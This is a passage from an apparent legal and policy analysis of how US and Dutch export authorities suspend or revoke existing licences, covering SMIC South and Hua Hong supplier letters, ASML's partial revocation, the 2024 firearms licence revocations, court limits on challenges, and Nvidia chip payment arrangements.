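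For advanced chip factories in China, the legal basis for these letters is section 744.23(b), part of BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS may require a licence for a particular sale if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a restricted use, such as making advanced chips. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct the notice. An official can give it by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days, so the restriction can start the day officials decide on it. Companies that receive no notice must still follow the general rule if they know their goods are going to a restricted use.

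An "is informed" letter may have little effect on an exporter that already has a licence for the same goods and buyer, because the letter imposes a licence requirement and the exporter can argue that it already meets it. The same dispute arises when BIS adds a buyer to the Entity List. To be sure of stopping licensed shipments, BIS has to suspend or revoke the licence.

### The letters about SMIC's most advanced plant

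BIS has used both approaches against SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In September 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department told suppliers of certain equipment by letter that they would now need individual licences, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. Earlier that year, the department had told companies asking for such licences that they did not need them.

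The letters that Commerce sent to American suppliers in late 2023 instead suspended permission to sell to SMIC South, the plant that experts believe made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The phone's release that August had surprised Washington. *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (Alper and Freifeld 2024), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who put the number of letters in the dozens. It describes them as licence suspensions, never as "is informed" letters.

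Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, gases and chemicals for chip production, confirmed to Reuters that it had been shipping under a valid export licence and stopped when the letters arrived. One of the unnamed sources said the halted shipments were worth millions of dollars. Reuters found no evidence that Entegris had broken any law, so the pre-2011 wording would have made this kind of case difficult for BIS.

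Commerce had good reason to suspend licences here, because another licence requirement would have added little. SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020, and in October 2022 BIS also restricted supplies to advanced Chinese chip factories. But Alper and Freifeld reported that the 2022 rules let companies with existing licences keep supplying the plant, and a source told them that Entegris did so until the end of 2023, more than a year after BIS introduced the rules.

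This is some of the best practical evidence that a licence can survive a later restriction. Like the Entity List rules, the current rule on advanced chip factories forbids exports "without a license", and an existing licence evidently met that requirement. The evidence is indirect for listings, because the 2022 restriction applied to a type of factory, not a named company. Reuters did not report whether Commerce issued Entegris's licence before or after SMIC was added to the Entity List.

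The effect on the plant is uncertain. Many suppliers had already stopped selling to it, and SMIC South could look for substitutes in China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Lita Shon-Roy, head of the market research firm Techcet, estimated that a sudden loss of American supplies could interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on the plant's stocks and whether it had already tested alternatives. A suspension does not affect goods already delivered, but it can hurt a factory that needs a constant supply of gases and chemicals. It would do much less harm to a cloud company that has received most of its order, because servers are not used up the way chemicals are.

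Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Commerce's handling of the case negligent for not acting sooner. A suspension could not recover anything Entegris had shipped during the delay.

Commerce used "is informed" letters again in April 2026 to restrict another chipmaker, Hua Hong. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* carried a Reuters report that at least a handful of companies had received the letters, and that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among them. The letters covered tools and materials for two Hua Hong sites that officials thought might make China's most advanced chips. One of the sites was apparently still under construction. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the move but argued that it would have no effect unless it also covered shipments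 from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

BIS can send letters quickly because it doesn't have to write a rule, but an exporter that does not receive one may still be free to make the sale. In 2022 Commerce restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of top AI chips to China by letter, and later turned the restrictions into rules for the whole industry. Under the Trump administration, Commerce has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with rules.

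### A Dutch licence withdrawn in part

The Netherlands has a similar power and used it on ASML, which makes lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January 2024, said the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML said this affected a small number of customers in China and that it did not expect a material effect on its 2023 results. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which also cited a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure.

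The licence was at most four months old, because the Netherlands had required and issued licences for these machines only since 1 September 2023, under the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023). ASML's licence covered shipments in 2023, and ThePrint (2024) reported that Chinese customers had been advised not to expect licences for the two models from 1 January 2024. The partial revocation therefore stopped some of the last machines ASML could have delivered before a cut-off its customers already knew about.

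Under the Dutch rule, the minister may withdraw a licence if the application contained incorrect or incomplete information, if someone has not complied with the licence's terms, or if national foreign and security policy calls for it. Under the EAR, by contrast, a false statement voids the licence automatically. The third Dutch ground closely resembles BIS's explanation for its 2011 amendment. It is so broad that the Dutch list probably constrains the minister little more than section 750.8(a) constrains BIS, and the article's wording also allows other grounds.

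Dutch legislators learned little about why the government had changed its mind. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), a member of the lower house asked what had happened since the government granted the licence and whether the US government had requested the withdrawal. The trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, declined to discuss individual licences or the content of talks with allies. He said that the government assesses the risk of undesirable end use in each case, which can lead it to revise an earlier assessment. He also said that it had granted only a few licences for exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China, and that each could cover several shipments.

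In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licensing to two older ASML lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said that the company would now apply for those licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. If the US government later objected to a buyer, it would have to persuade the Dutch government to withdraw the licence, because BIS can revoke only licences it has issued.

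## Reopening many licences at once by rule, order or statute

BIS can also use its power under section 750.8 on many licences at once. In 2024 it revoked about 1,300 licences to export firearms and related goods to private buyers in 36 countries, and cut short others elsewhere. It faced much the same problem as it does with a newly listed company, because exporters still held multi-year licences that officials had approved under a more lenient policy. In September 2025 BIS reversed the stricter policy behind the 2024 decisions.

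### A pause that left old licences alone

The State Department licensed most American firearms exports until March 2020, when Commerce took over licensing for non-automatic and semi-automatic guns up to .50 calibre. On 27 October 2023 Commerce stopped issuing new licences for many of these guns, their parts and ammunition while it reviewed its policy. The seven-month pause covered sales to private buyers, such as gun shops and distributors, outside Ukraine, Israel and most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

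Exporters could keep using the licences they already had. An exporter with three years left on a licence could keep supplying a distributor in Guatemala, while a competitor that applied in November had to wait.

BIS's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024), the rule that ended the pause, set out the evidence that had worried officials. Police in Belize, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras recovered and traced about 27,000 firearms between 2015 and 2019, and nearly 20 per cent were American guns that had been lawfully exported and then diverted. At least 37 per cent of the guns that countries outside North America submitted for tracing between 2017 and 2021 were lawful American exports. BIS also described a political assassination carried out with a gun it had licensed for export to a neighbouring country.

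These figures are good evidence that diversion happens, but they don't show how risky a typical sale is. They measure how many traced crime guns were lawfully exported. To estimate the risk, BIS would need the share of lawfully exported guns that end up in crime. Police also choose which guns to trace, so the traced guns may not be representative. BIS had a reasonable case for examining these sales more closely, but a weaker one for assuming that any particular distributor was a danger.

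### Choosing which licences to revoke

The State Department compared countries on firearms trafficking, terrorism, corruption, drug trafficking and similar risks, and identified 36 where private buyers posed a substantial risk of diversion or misuse. Most are in the Western Hemisphere and Africa. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for new applications to supply private buyers in these 36 countries.

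That left the existing licences, which could have kept the trade going for several more years. BIS divided them by type of buyer and by country.

| Buyer | Existing licence | New application from 30 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private buyer in one of the 36 countries | Revoked on 1 July 2024 | Presumption of denial |
| Private buyer in most other countries | Expired by 30 May 2025 at the latest | Usually case-by-case review |
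| Private buyer in Israel, Ukraine or most Wassenaar countries | Kept its expiry date | Usually case-by-case review |
| Government buyer | Kept its expiry date | Case-by-case review |

Countries under a US arms embargo were not among the 36, because a stricter review policy already applied to them. BIS also cut the usual term of new firearms licences from four years to one, so officials could consider changing conditions abroad. Shortening the older licences brought them into line with the new term.

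BIS revoked the licences because officials had not reviewed them under the new policy, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024). It did not claim to have found anything wrong with each buyer. If only some of the exports on a licence fell within the class, BIS could revoke the licence in part and let the exporter ship the remaining items.

Exporters could reapply "without prejudice", meaning that BIS would not hold the revocation against them. But while they could previously ship unless officials found a reason to stop them, they would now face the presumption of denial and have to show that their particular sale did not carry a substantial risk.

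Reviewing each buyer separately would have been fairer to reliable distributors, but BIS was poorly equipped to do it. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 310 checks on foreign recipients of firearms and related goods in the three fiscal years to 2023. BIS had no staff dedicated to these checks in the regions at high risk of diversion. It sometimes relied on Commerce's trade promotion officials, who might have introduced the American exporter to the distributor they were later asked to inspect.

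### Sixty days' notice, but no savings clause

BIS published the rule on 30 April 2024 and planned to write to the affected exporters that day or shortly after, about 60 days before revoking their licences. It did not have to warn them, but it wanted them to be able to complete planned shipments without disrupting trade.

The protection ended on 1 July. If a shipment was still incomplete when BIS revoked the licence, the exporter could not lawfully finish it without further permission. BIS warned exporters to be careful with late shipments but did not define "complete" in its guidance. A cautious exporter would have made sure the goods reached the buyer before the deadline.

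This is harsher than the savings clause in a typical Entity List rule. It may also help explain why that clause leaves out goods travelling under an individual licence, since BIS can stop those goods in transit by expressly revoking the licence. Its decision to do so for firearms fits the view that a licence otherwise remains valid after a change in policy.

Advance notice of a revocation may give buyers time to stockpile. BIS cited stockpiling as one reason for revoking the firearms licences, yet it let exporters keep shipping under them for two months. It evidently judged that the benefit to ongoing trade was worth the risk.

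BIS accepted public comments on the rule until 1 July, the day it revoked the licences, so it could not have considered all of them before doing so. Exporters could appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security until 15 August, but BIS pointed out that a new application had usually been quicker than an appeal.

### How much trade the revocations stopped

Commerce officials told GAO that the roughly 1,300 revoked licences had an estimated remaining value of $975 million, an average of about $750,000 each. Exporters had used an average of only 11 per cent of the licences' value. Most of what BIS had authorised had therefore not yet shipped, which is when revoking a licence has the most effect.

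The $975 million greatly overstates the sales that exporters were likely to lose. American companies exported $101 million of non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms to the 36 countries in the three fiscal years from 2021 to 2023, or about $34 million a year. The remaining value of the licences was nearly ten times the three-year total. The two figures don't cover exactly the same sales, because the licences also covered goods such as ammunition and the export figure includes guns sold to governments. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

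A better explanation is that Commerce had not normally required a purchase order with an application. Exporters could ask for permission to sell far more than anyone had ordered, and had four years to use it. The State Department had required purchase orders and limited each licence to the amount ordered. The 2024 rule restored the requirement for many private and government sales outside the Wassenaar countries BIS trusted most.

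Estimates of the commercial damage varied widely. Some commenters on the rule expected the presumption of denial to cost about $40 million a year, or 7 per cent of American firearms exports, which is close to the GAO export figures. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025) quoted Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as saying the whole rule cost nearly $500 million a year. That is more than total American firearms exports, which GAO found averaged about $340 million a year from 2021 to 2023. Lee's figure may include ammunition, optics and other goods, but it cannot be the cost of the revocations alone.

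The Missouri Attorney General's Office (2024) complained that BIS had given no data on the economic effect of revoking the licences. BIS did estimate that the revocations and shortened terms together would produce 270 extra one-time applications. Even if all of these had been to replace revoked licences, that would have been about one application for every five revoked. BIS apparently thought that many exporters would give up or combine several sales in one application, or had never had real plans to use their licences.

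### Why BIS reversed the policy

On 29 September 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS withdrew most of the rule. It removed the list of 36 countries and the presumption of denial, and restored the four-year term. It kept the new classification numbers for semi-automatic firearms, partly because exporters had already paid to adapt to them. The numbers also help BIS track exports.

In the final rule, BIS argued that it had treated civilian firearms more strictly than some military goods under its control. It also thought the earlier rule had harmed American manufacturers and taken staff away from licence applications that mattered more to national security. It expected the changes in how firearms are classified and controlled to reduce applications by 1,200 a year. It concluded that the ordinary review of each application was enough to address diversion, and that officials could still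 refuse a buyer implicated in human rights abuses or organised crime.

The main change behind BIS's reversal was in how officials weighed the risk of diversion against the burden on exporters. BIS did not base the reversal on a finding that the 36 countries had become safer, and it acknowledged that it had no specific figures on how much the presumption of denial had harmed businesses.

Politics clearly played a part in the reversal. BIS's *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025), the press release announcing it, quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler condemning the previous administration's "war on the Second Amendment". BIS's own replies to public comments contradict him, stating that the 2024 rule did not affect the rights of gun owners in the United States because it dealt only with exports and trade abroad. The arguments about cost and proportion are more persuasive,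 though they would also have justified a narrower change, such as keeping the stricter policy for the few countries with the worst record of diversion.

Reversing the policy was much easier than undoing its effect on licences. BIS had revoked one group 15 months earlier, and the last of the shortened licences had expired in May 2025. The changes BIS listed in the final rule did not include reinstating any of these licences. An exporter that still wanted to supply a distributor in Guatemala would have had to apply again, though under a more favourable policy. Some of the revoked licences would have expired before the final rule anyway.

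When BIS restored the four-year term, it kept the power it had used, noting that it could still issue shorter licences and revoke existing ones if circumstances changed. The administration objected to how its predecessor had treated firearms exporters, but not to the idea that BIS may reopen a licence it has already granted.

### A veto for Congress

Some commenters asked Commerce to restore notifications to Congress for certain firearms exports and to refuse any licence that Congress disapproved of. BIS rejected this and removed the section of the EAR on notifying Congress about certain semi-automatic firearms. It argued that no statute required the notifications, and that ECRA gave BIS the job of deciding whether a sale would harm national security or foreign policy. It wrote that making Congress responsible for approving or denying applications would be "contrary to ECRA".

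That argument concerns current law, which Congress can change. BIS's position implies that legislators who wanted a veto over AI chip exports would have to pass a statute rather than expect the agency to create one by regulation. The statute would also need to address licences already issued. A veto that applied only to new applications would, like the 2023 pause on firearms, leave exporters free to use the licences they had.

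Congress could cancel existing licences itself. It would then have to decide, as BIS did in 2024, which buyers to exempt, how much notice to give and what to do about goods at sea. A statute would be harder to reverse than the firearms rule, since a new administration could not withdraw it by publishing another rule. This would give exporters and foreign buyers more certainty, but mistakes would take longer to correct.

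### Doing the same for listed companies

BIS could use the firearms method for the Entity List by revoking every licence that names a listed company. Identifying those licences would be fairly simple, because officials could compare the names on each licence with the list. It would be harder if the Affiliates Rule returned and BIS wanted to include unlisted subsidiaries, because officials would also have to know who owned each buyer.

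The firearms timetable would work badly for AI servers. In the earlier example, the manufacturer has 550 servers in its American warehouse when BIS lists the Chinese cloud company. With 60 days' notice, the manufacturer could probably ship all of them before the revocation took effect, and the 50 servers already at sea would have time to arrive. Cutting the licence to one year would be even less effective, because the buyer could receive the whole order within that year and not need a renewal.

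BIS could avoid this by suspending the licences immediately, as Commerce did with SMIC South's suppliers, and reviewing them afterwards. A suspension is also easier to undo than a revocation. If officials decided that a sale was acceptable, they could lift the suspension and the exporter could use the rest of the licence's term without filing a new application, which would face a presumption of denial.

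Exemptions would need more thought than they did for firearms, where BIS could separate government buyers from private ones. That distinction would make little sense for companies listed because of their links to the Chinese military. A better basis would be the review policy in each company's entry. BIS could suspend licences for goods that face a presumption of denial and keep those for goods it still reviews case by case.

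## Legal and administrative limits on taking a licence back

An exporter that loses a licence has few legal ways to get it back. Congress has exempted BIS from the procedures that most federal agencies follow before they withdraw a licence, and courts have been reluctant to overturn such decisions or award compensation for them. Practical problems are more likely than legal ones to keep BIS from revoking licences. It has about 500 staff, has lost several longtime officials since early 2025, and doesn't always know every company that takes part in a licensed sale.

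### The exemption from normal procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act sets default rules for how federal agencies make decisions and lets people challenge those decisions in court. Its rule on withdrawing licences is in section 558(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify this, and give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted wilfully or "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

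ECRA removes this protection for export licences. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA from section 558 and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A later statute can override the Administrative Procedure Act only if it does so expressly, and ECRA meets this test because it lists the excluded sections by number. Before ECRA was enacted in 2018, the Export Administration Act of 1979, in the appendix to Title 50, contained a nearly identical exemption.

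The exemption does not cover civil penalties. ECRA allows BIS to revoke a licence as a penalty for a violation, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. BIS can avoid these requirements by revoking the licence as a preventive measure under section 750.8, which is also the natural choice when the exporter has done nothing wrong but officials are worried about the buyer.

Section 558(c) might not have helped such an exporter much anyway. BIS could invoke the public interest to skip the notice, and a chance to comply is of little use to a company that already complies. Exporters would value the section's other protection, which keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applies in time. An export licence expires even while an application for a new one is pending, so a slow decision can stop a sale as effectively as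 a revocation.

The loss of judicial review matters more. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or ignores important evidence, but an exporter cannot challenge a revocation in court on those grounds.

When BIS intends to refuse a licence application, it gives the applicant its reasons, time to reply and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The refusal becomes final unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day after this notice that it has changed its mind. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. A licence holder gets no such warning before BIS takes its licence back, though it may already have built the goods and signed contracts.

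An exporter warned that it will lose its licence might rush to ship its remaining goods. That risk justifies taking the licence back before a hearing, but the exporter should still get one afterwards.

### Appealing within BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 756* appears to allow an appeal against a revocation. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action may ask the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, to reconsider it. The rule excludes some decisions from appeal, including issuing a regulation and refusing to remove a company from the Entity List, but it does not list revoking a licence among them. BIS evidently reads the rule the same way, since in 2024 it gave firearms exporters until 15 August to appeal, 45 days after it revoked their licences.

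An appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice and explain how the decision harms the exporter. The exporter may ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary can refuse. The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time" and give reasons in writing. Since section 750.8 does not require BIS to explain a revocation, an appeal may be the exporter's first chance to find out why it lost the licence.

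The appeal is decided by the Under Secretary, who runs the agency that revoked the licence and may have approved the decision personally. There is no further appeal within the government. The revocation stays in effect during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to pause it, so the American manufacturer with 550 AI servers in its warehouse might win its appeal only after the buyer has gone elsewhere or newer chips have reduced the servers' value.

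Parties other than licence holders can also appeal, so the Chinese cloud company that ordered the servers could argue that it qualifies. But it could not use the appeal to get off the Entity List, and while it remained listed, BIS would have a ready reason to uphold the revocation.

### Challenging BIS in court

Changji Esquel Textile, which owned a spinning mill in Xinjiang, brought the leading case on ECRA's exemption. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labour by members of Muslim minorities. The company denied the allegation and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have given it relief while the case continued. It argued that ECRA requires Commerce to list foreign parties that pose dangers such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, and that this part of the statute does not mention human rights.

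The federal appeals court in Washington turned the company down. Judge Katsas's opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) held that the exemption ruled out ordinary review and left only a claim that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To succeed, a company must show three things:

- Congress ruled out judicial review by implication, not expressly
- the company has no other way to have its claim reviewed
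- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory"

The court decided the case on the last requirement, finding nothing that clearly prohibited the listing. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute, and protecting human rights is one of the statute's stated aims. The court gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. It repeated an earlier judge's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

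An exporter challenging a revocation would face the same test, because the exemption covers licensing as well as listing. It would need to show that BIS had broken a clear command in ECRA, which has no general rule against withdrawing a licence. Arguing that BIS had broken its own regulations would probably not help either, since the court doubted that this could support an *ultra vires* claim. BIS also removed the most useful limit from those regulations in 2011, when it stopped tying revocation to a violation. If a case went ahead, the government could show classified evidence to the judge in private.

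*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) is more optimistic about challenges to BIS. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney argues that this exposes agencies to challenge when they rely on broad terms such as "national security", as BIS does when it adds companies to the Entity List. For licences, the argument is weaker than it first appears, because *Loper Bright* rests on the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA exempts BIS. The court in *Changji Esquel* also applied a standard even more favourable to the government than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* does not obviously undermine its decision.

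No court appears to have ruled on the revocation of an individual BIS licence in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent dispute concerns access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Eleven days later, an American legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 sued the government and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In its complaint, as summarised in MLex's *Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), the company argues among other things that the order exceeds the authority granted by ECRA.

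Legion's case is only a partial guide to revocations, because BIS imposed a new restriction rather than withdrawing a licence. The government had not published the order or its legal basis, though Just Security considered ECRA the most likely basis. If ECRA is the basis, Legion's claim under it has to meet the *Changji Esquel* test.

### Compensation for a lost licence

Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that ECRA's exemption does not prevent constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, but courts have held that a permission the government can revoke is not property in this sense.

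The principle goes back to the Iran hostage crisis. In 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. The Treasury then licensed American creditors to obtain court attachments, which reserved some of those assets to pay a future judgment. Its regulations allowed it to revoke the licences at any time. Dames & Moore, whose subsidiary had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear plant, obtained attachments for a debt of about $3.4 million. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the hostages, Carter revoked the licences and cancelled the attachments.

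In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government's cancellation of a company's attachments on Iranian assets was not a taking, because the company had known from the start that its interest in the assets was conditional. The court left open whether the government might owe compensation for suspending the company's claim for the debt itself, which existed independently of any licence. By the same logic, an export licence is conditional, but the exporter's ownership of its goods and its right to payment for earlier deliveries are not.

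An exporter might reply that it spent money because it had a valid licence. A gun importer made this argument in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993). In December 1988 Mitchell renewed its permits to import about 9,000 semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia. In March 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) announced that it had stopped processing new applications, but it told Mitchell that it could rely on its existing permits. Mitchell confirmed an order. A week after the announcement, ATF suspended the existing permits too, and it later banned the rifles.

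Mitchell lost, even though ATF had reassured it. The court reasoned that the company had voluntarily entered a business under "pervasive Government control" and that its hope of selling the rifles in the United States depended entirely on the permits. Mitchell still owned the rifles and could sell them abroad or modify them to meet the new rules. It modified and disposed of about half. The court reached the same conclusion about a 90-day suspension of permits for another type of rifle, which suggests that an exporter would not receive compensation for a temporary suspension either.

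The closest case to revoking a licence for a Chinese buyer is *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Bryson's 1996 opinion for the same appeals court. In May 1994 President Clinton banned arms imports from China over human rights abuses. A month later ATF told importers that it had revoked their permits, with effect from 28 May. The importers accepted that the President could refuse new permits but argued that he could not cancel existing ones. The court disagreed, holding that a power to "control" imports includes the power to revoke permission as well as to refuse it.

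The importers' constitutional claims also failed. The importers had always risked losing their permits, and the court held that due process does not require the government to insure companies against "that kind of commercial risk". This reasoning applies readily to BIS licences, which, like the permits, can be revoked without notice and involve foreign policy.

An exporter of AI servers could point out that these cases involved weapons or frozen foreign assets, while servers are ordinary commercial goods. That difference probably isn't enough, because selling advanced chips to China also depends on a permission that the government can withdraw. The exporter would have a stronger claim if BIS ordered the 50 servers at sea into a warehouse and never returned them, since the government would then have taken the goods themselves and not just one opportunity to sell them.

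Congress can give importers more protection than the Constitution requires. After the 1994 ban on arms imports, it passed a law allowing in arms that were in transit, in port, or in a bonded warehouse or foreign trade zone on 26 May. That law protected importers who held permits, whereas the usual savings clause in an Entity List rule does not mention goods travelling under an individual licence.

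### The lost rule on contract sanctity

American exporters once had much better protection against changes in foreign policy. In 1985 Congress added section 6(m), the contract sanctity rule, to the Export Administration Act of 1979. Under this rule, the President could not use a new foreign policy control to block exports under a licence already issued, or sales under a contract signed before he told Congress that he planned to impose the control.

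The President could override the rule only by certifying to Congress that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests, that stopping the exports would help remedy the situation, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

The rule would have made it hard for the government to revoke a licence over later objections to the buyer's human rights record. It would have been less useful to a company supplying AI chips to a buyer with links to the Chinese military, because it did not apply to national security controls, which had their own section of the Act.

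ECRA repealed most of the 1979 Act and has no equivalent rule, and its savings section left older licences open to revocation. The EAR still list "contract sanctity" dates for some terrorism-related controls. Officials use these dates to help decide which policy applies to an application, but the dates do not stop BIS from revoking a licence.

### Charging for a licence

BIS has wide discretion over licence conditions, but ECRA bans fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a licence. The Trump administration tested this limit in August 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue. For the more powerful H200, the administration instead charges a 25 per cent import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way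 to China.

Dong, of the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that both payments violate the ban. The 15 per cent payment is the clearer case, because Trump described it as something Nvidia would give the country in return for the licences. Unlike the claim in *Changji Esquel*, a challenge to this payment could rely on a specific prohibition in ECRA, so the challenge might pass the *ultra vires* test.

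For the H200, the government can reply that it collects a tariff under a different statute and that BIS charges nothing for considering the application. Dong considers this separation artificial. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and almost every other domestic use, so in practice it applies to chips bound for China. Exporters cannot sell those chips without sending them through the United States.

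The Constitution raises two further problems. It gives Congress the power to tax, and neither payment is related to BIS's costs in reviewing an application. The Export Clause also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. This objection is stronger against the H200 duty than against the H20 payment, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and only the H200s have to leave from the United States. The Supreme Court once struck down a stamp tax on insurance for export voyages because insurance was an integral part of exporting, and Dong argues that the H200 duty is comparable. The H200 arrangement therefore helps the government avoid the ban on fees but weakens its position under the Export Clause.

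BIS might also try to revise an existing licence to require a payment. The ban on fees applies less clearly in that case, because officials have finished considering the application and the government could argue that a later payment is unconnected to it. The constitutional objections would still apply, but an exporter might rather pay than sue an agency that can revoke its licence without giving reasons.

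Other companies may be more willing to sue. Dong suggests rival chipmakers, cloud providers and American customers who face higher prices or longer waits because Nvidia is supplying China. States might also sue if the payments reduced the profits they tax. If a challenge succeeded, the court might strike out the payment and leave the licences in force. But competitors would argue that BIS would never have granted the licences without the payment, and if the court agreed, the government might have to decide again whether to allow the sales.

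### The role of other departments

Part 750 gives each stage of a dispute over a licence application its own deadline and voting rule.

| Stage | How it decides | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Decision by the chair | 14 days after the departments' recommendations are due | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
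| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | Personal decision | No limit in Part 750 | None |

These deadlines, plus the time for initial processing and the departments' review, add up to exactly 90 days. Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can appeal a dispute to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can take it to the Review Board or the President. ECRA allows the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including satellites, jet engine technology and "emerging or foundational technology". On other subjects, its chair can overrule the other departments, subject to appeal.

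This procedure covers the "final disposition of a license application", and nothing in Part 750 applies it to revocations. Section 750.8 gives the other departments no formal role in revocations. As written, the rules let BIS revoke a licence over the State Department's objections, even if all the departments agreed to grant it. ECRA does call for the Commerce Secretary to consult other agencies when using its powers, and BIS would probably do so in an important case.

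Because of this gap, another department also cannot use the procedure to force a revocation. If the Defense Department learns that the cloud company in the example is working for the Chinese military, it can propose adding the company to the Entity List and win a majority vote in the End-User Review Committee. But if the manufacturer's licence remains valid after the listing, the Defense Department still has to persuade Commerce or the President to stop the export of the remaining 550 servers.

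This arrangement lets BIS act quickly. If every disputed revocation had to go through the full procedure, the manufacturer could keep shipping for weeks or months unless BIS suspended the licence first. A reasonable compromise would be to let BIS suspend a licence on its own authority but involve the other departments in deciding whether to restore or revoke it. They are already involved if the exporter applies for a new licence, because the normal procedure applies.

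BIS can revoke a single licence by letter without first notifying Congress. The President must, however, give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed amendment to the EAR, such as the 2024 firearms rule.

### Fewer experienced staff and slower licensing

BIS has had fewer experienced people to do this work since President Trump returned to office. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), Timura and Toussaint describe a 500-person agency that lost a series of longtime officials in the administration's first year and issued new regulations more slowly. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that BIS was also processing licences more slowly on average, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown, but saw signs that the agency was becoming more active again.

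BIS's workload has grown at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing bottlenecks, staff departures and a lack of policy direction threatened the President's goal of selling more American AI chips abroad. BIS was then vetting Nvidia's proposed sales to China and the Middle East, among other tasks.

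Revocation can be quick even when licensing is slow, since officials can write a suspension letter much faster than they can review a complex application. They have more demanding work before the letter, when they reassess the buyer and decide which of its licences to stop, and after it, when they deal with appeals and new applications from the exporters.

If BIS suspended every affected licence at once, a staff shortage would mainly hurt exporters, including those with sales that officials would eventually have allowed.

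### Finding every affected licence

Part 750 lets exporters make some changes to a licensed sale without telling BIS. Comparing the names on licences with the Entity List therefore won't reveal every sale in which a newly listed company takes part.

The biggest gap concerns intermediaries. An exporter can usually replace the intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, with another in the destination country without notifying BIS. If the manufacturer switches from the Shanghai forwarder named on its licence to another, and BIS later lists the new one, the listing restricts the sale even though the new forwarder's name isn't on the licence. Some exporters whose goods pass through other countries also don't know the intermediary when they apply, and must give BIS the name later in a separate letter.

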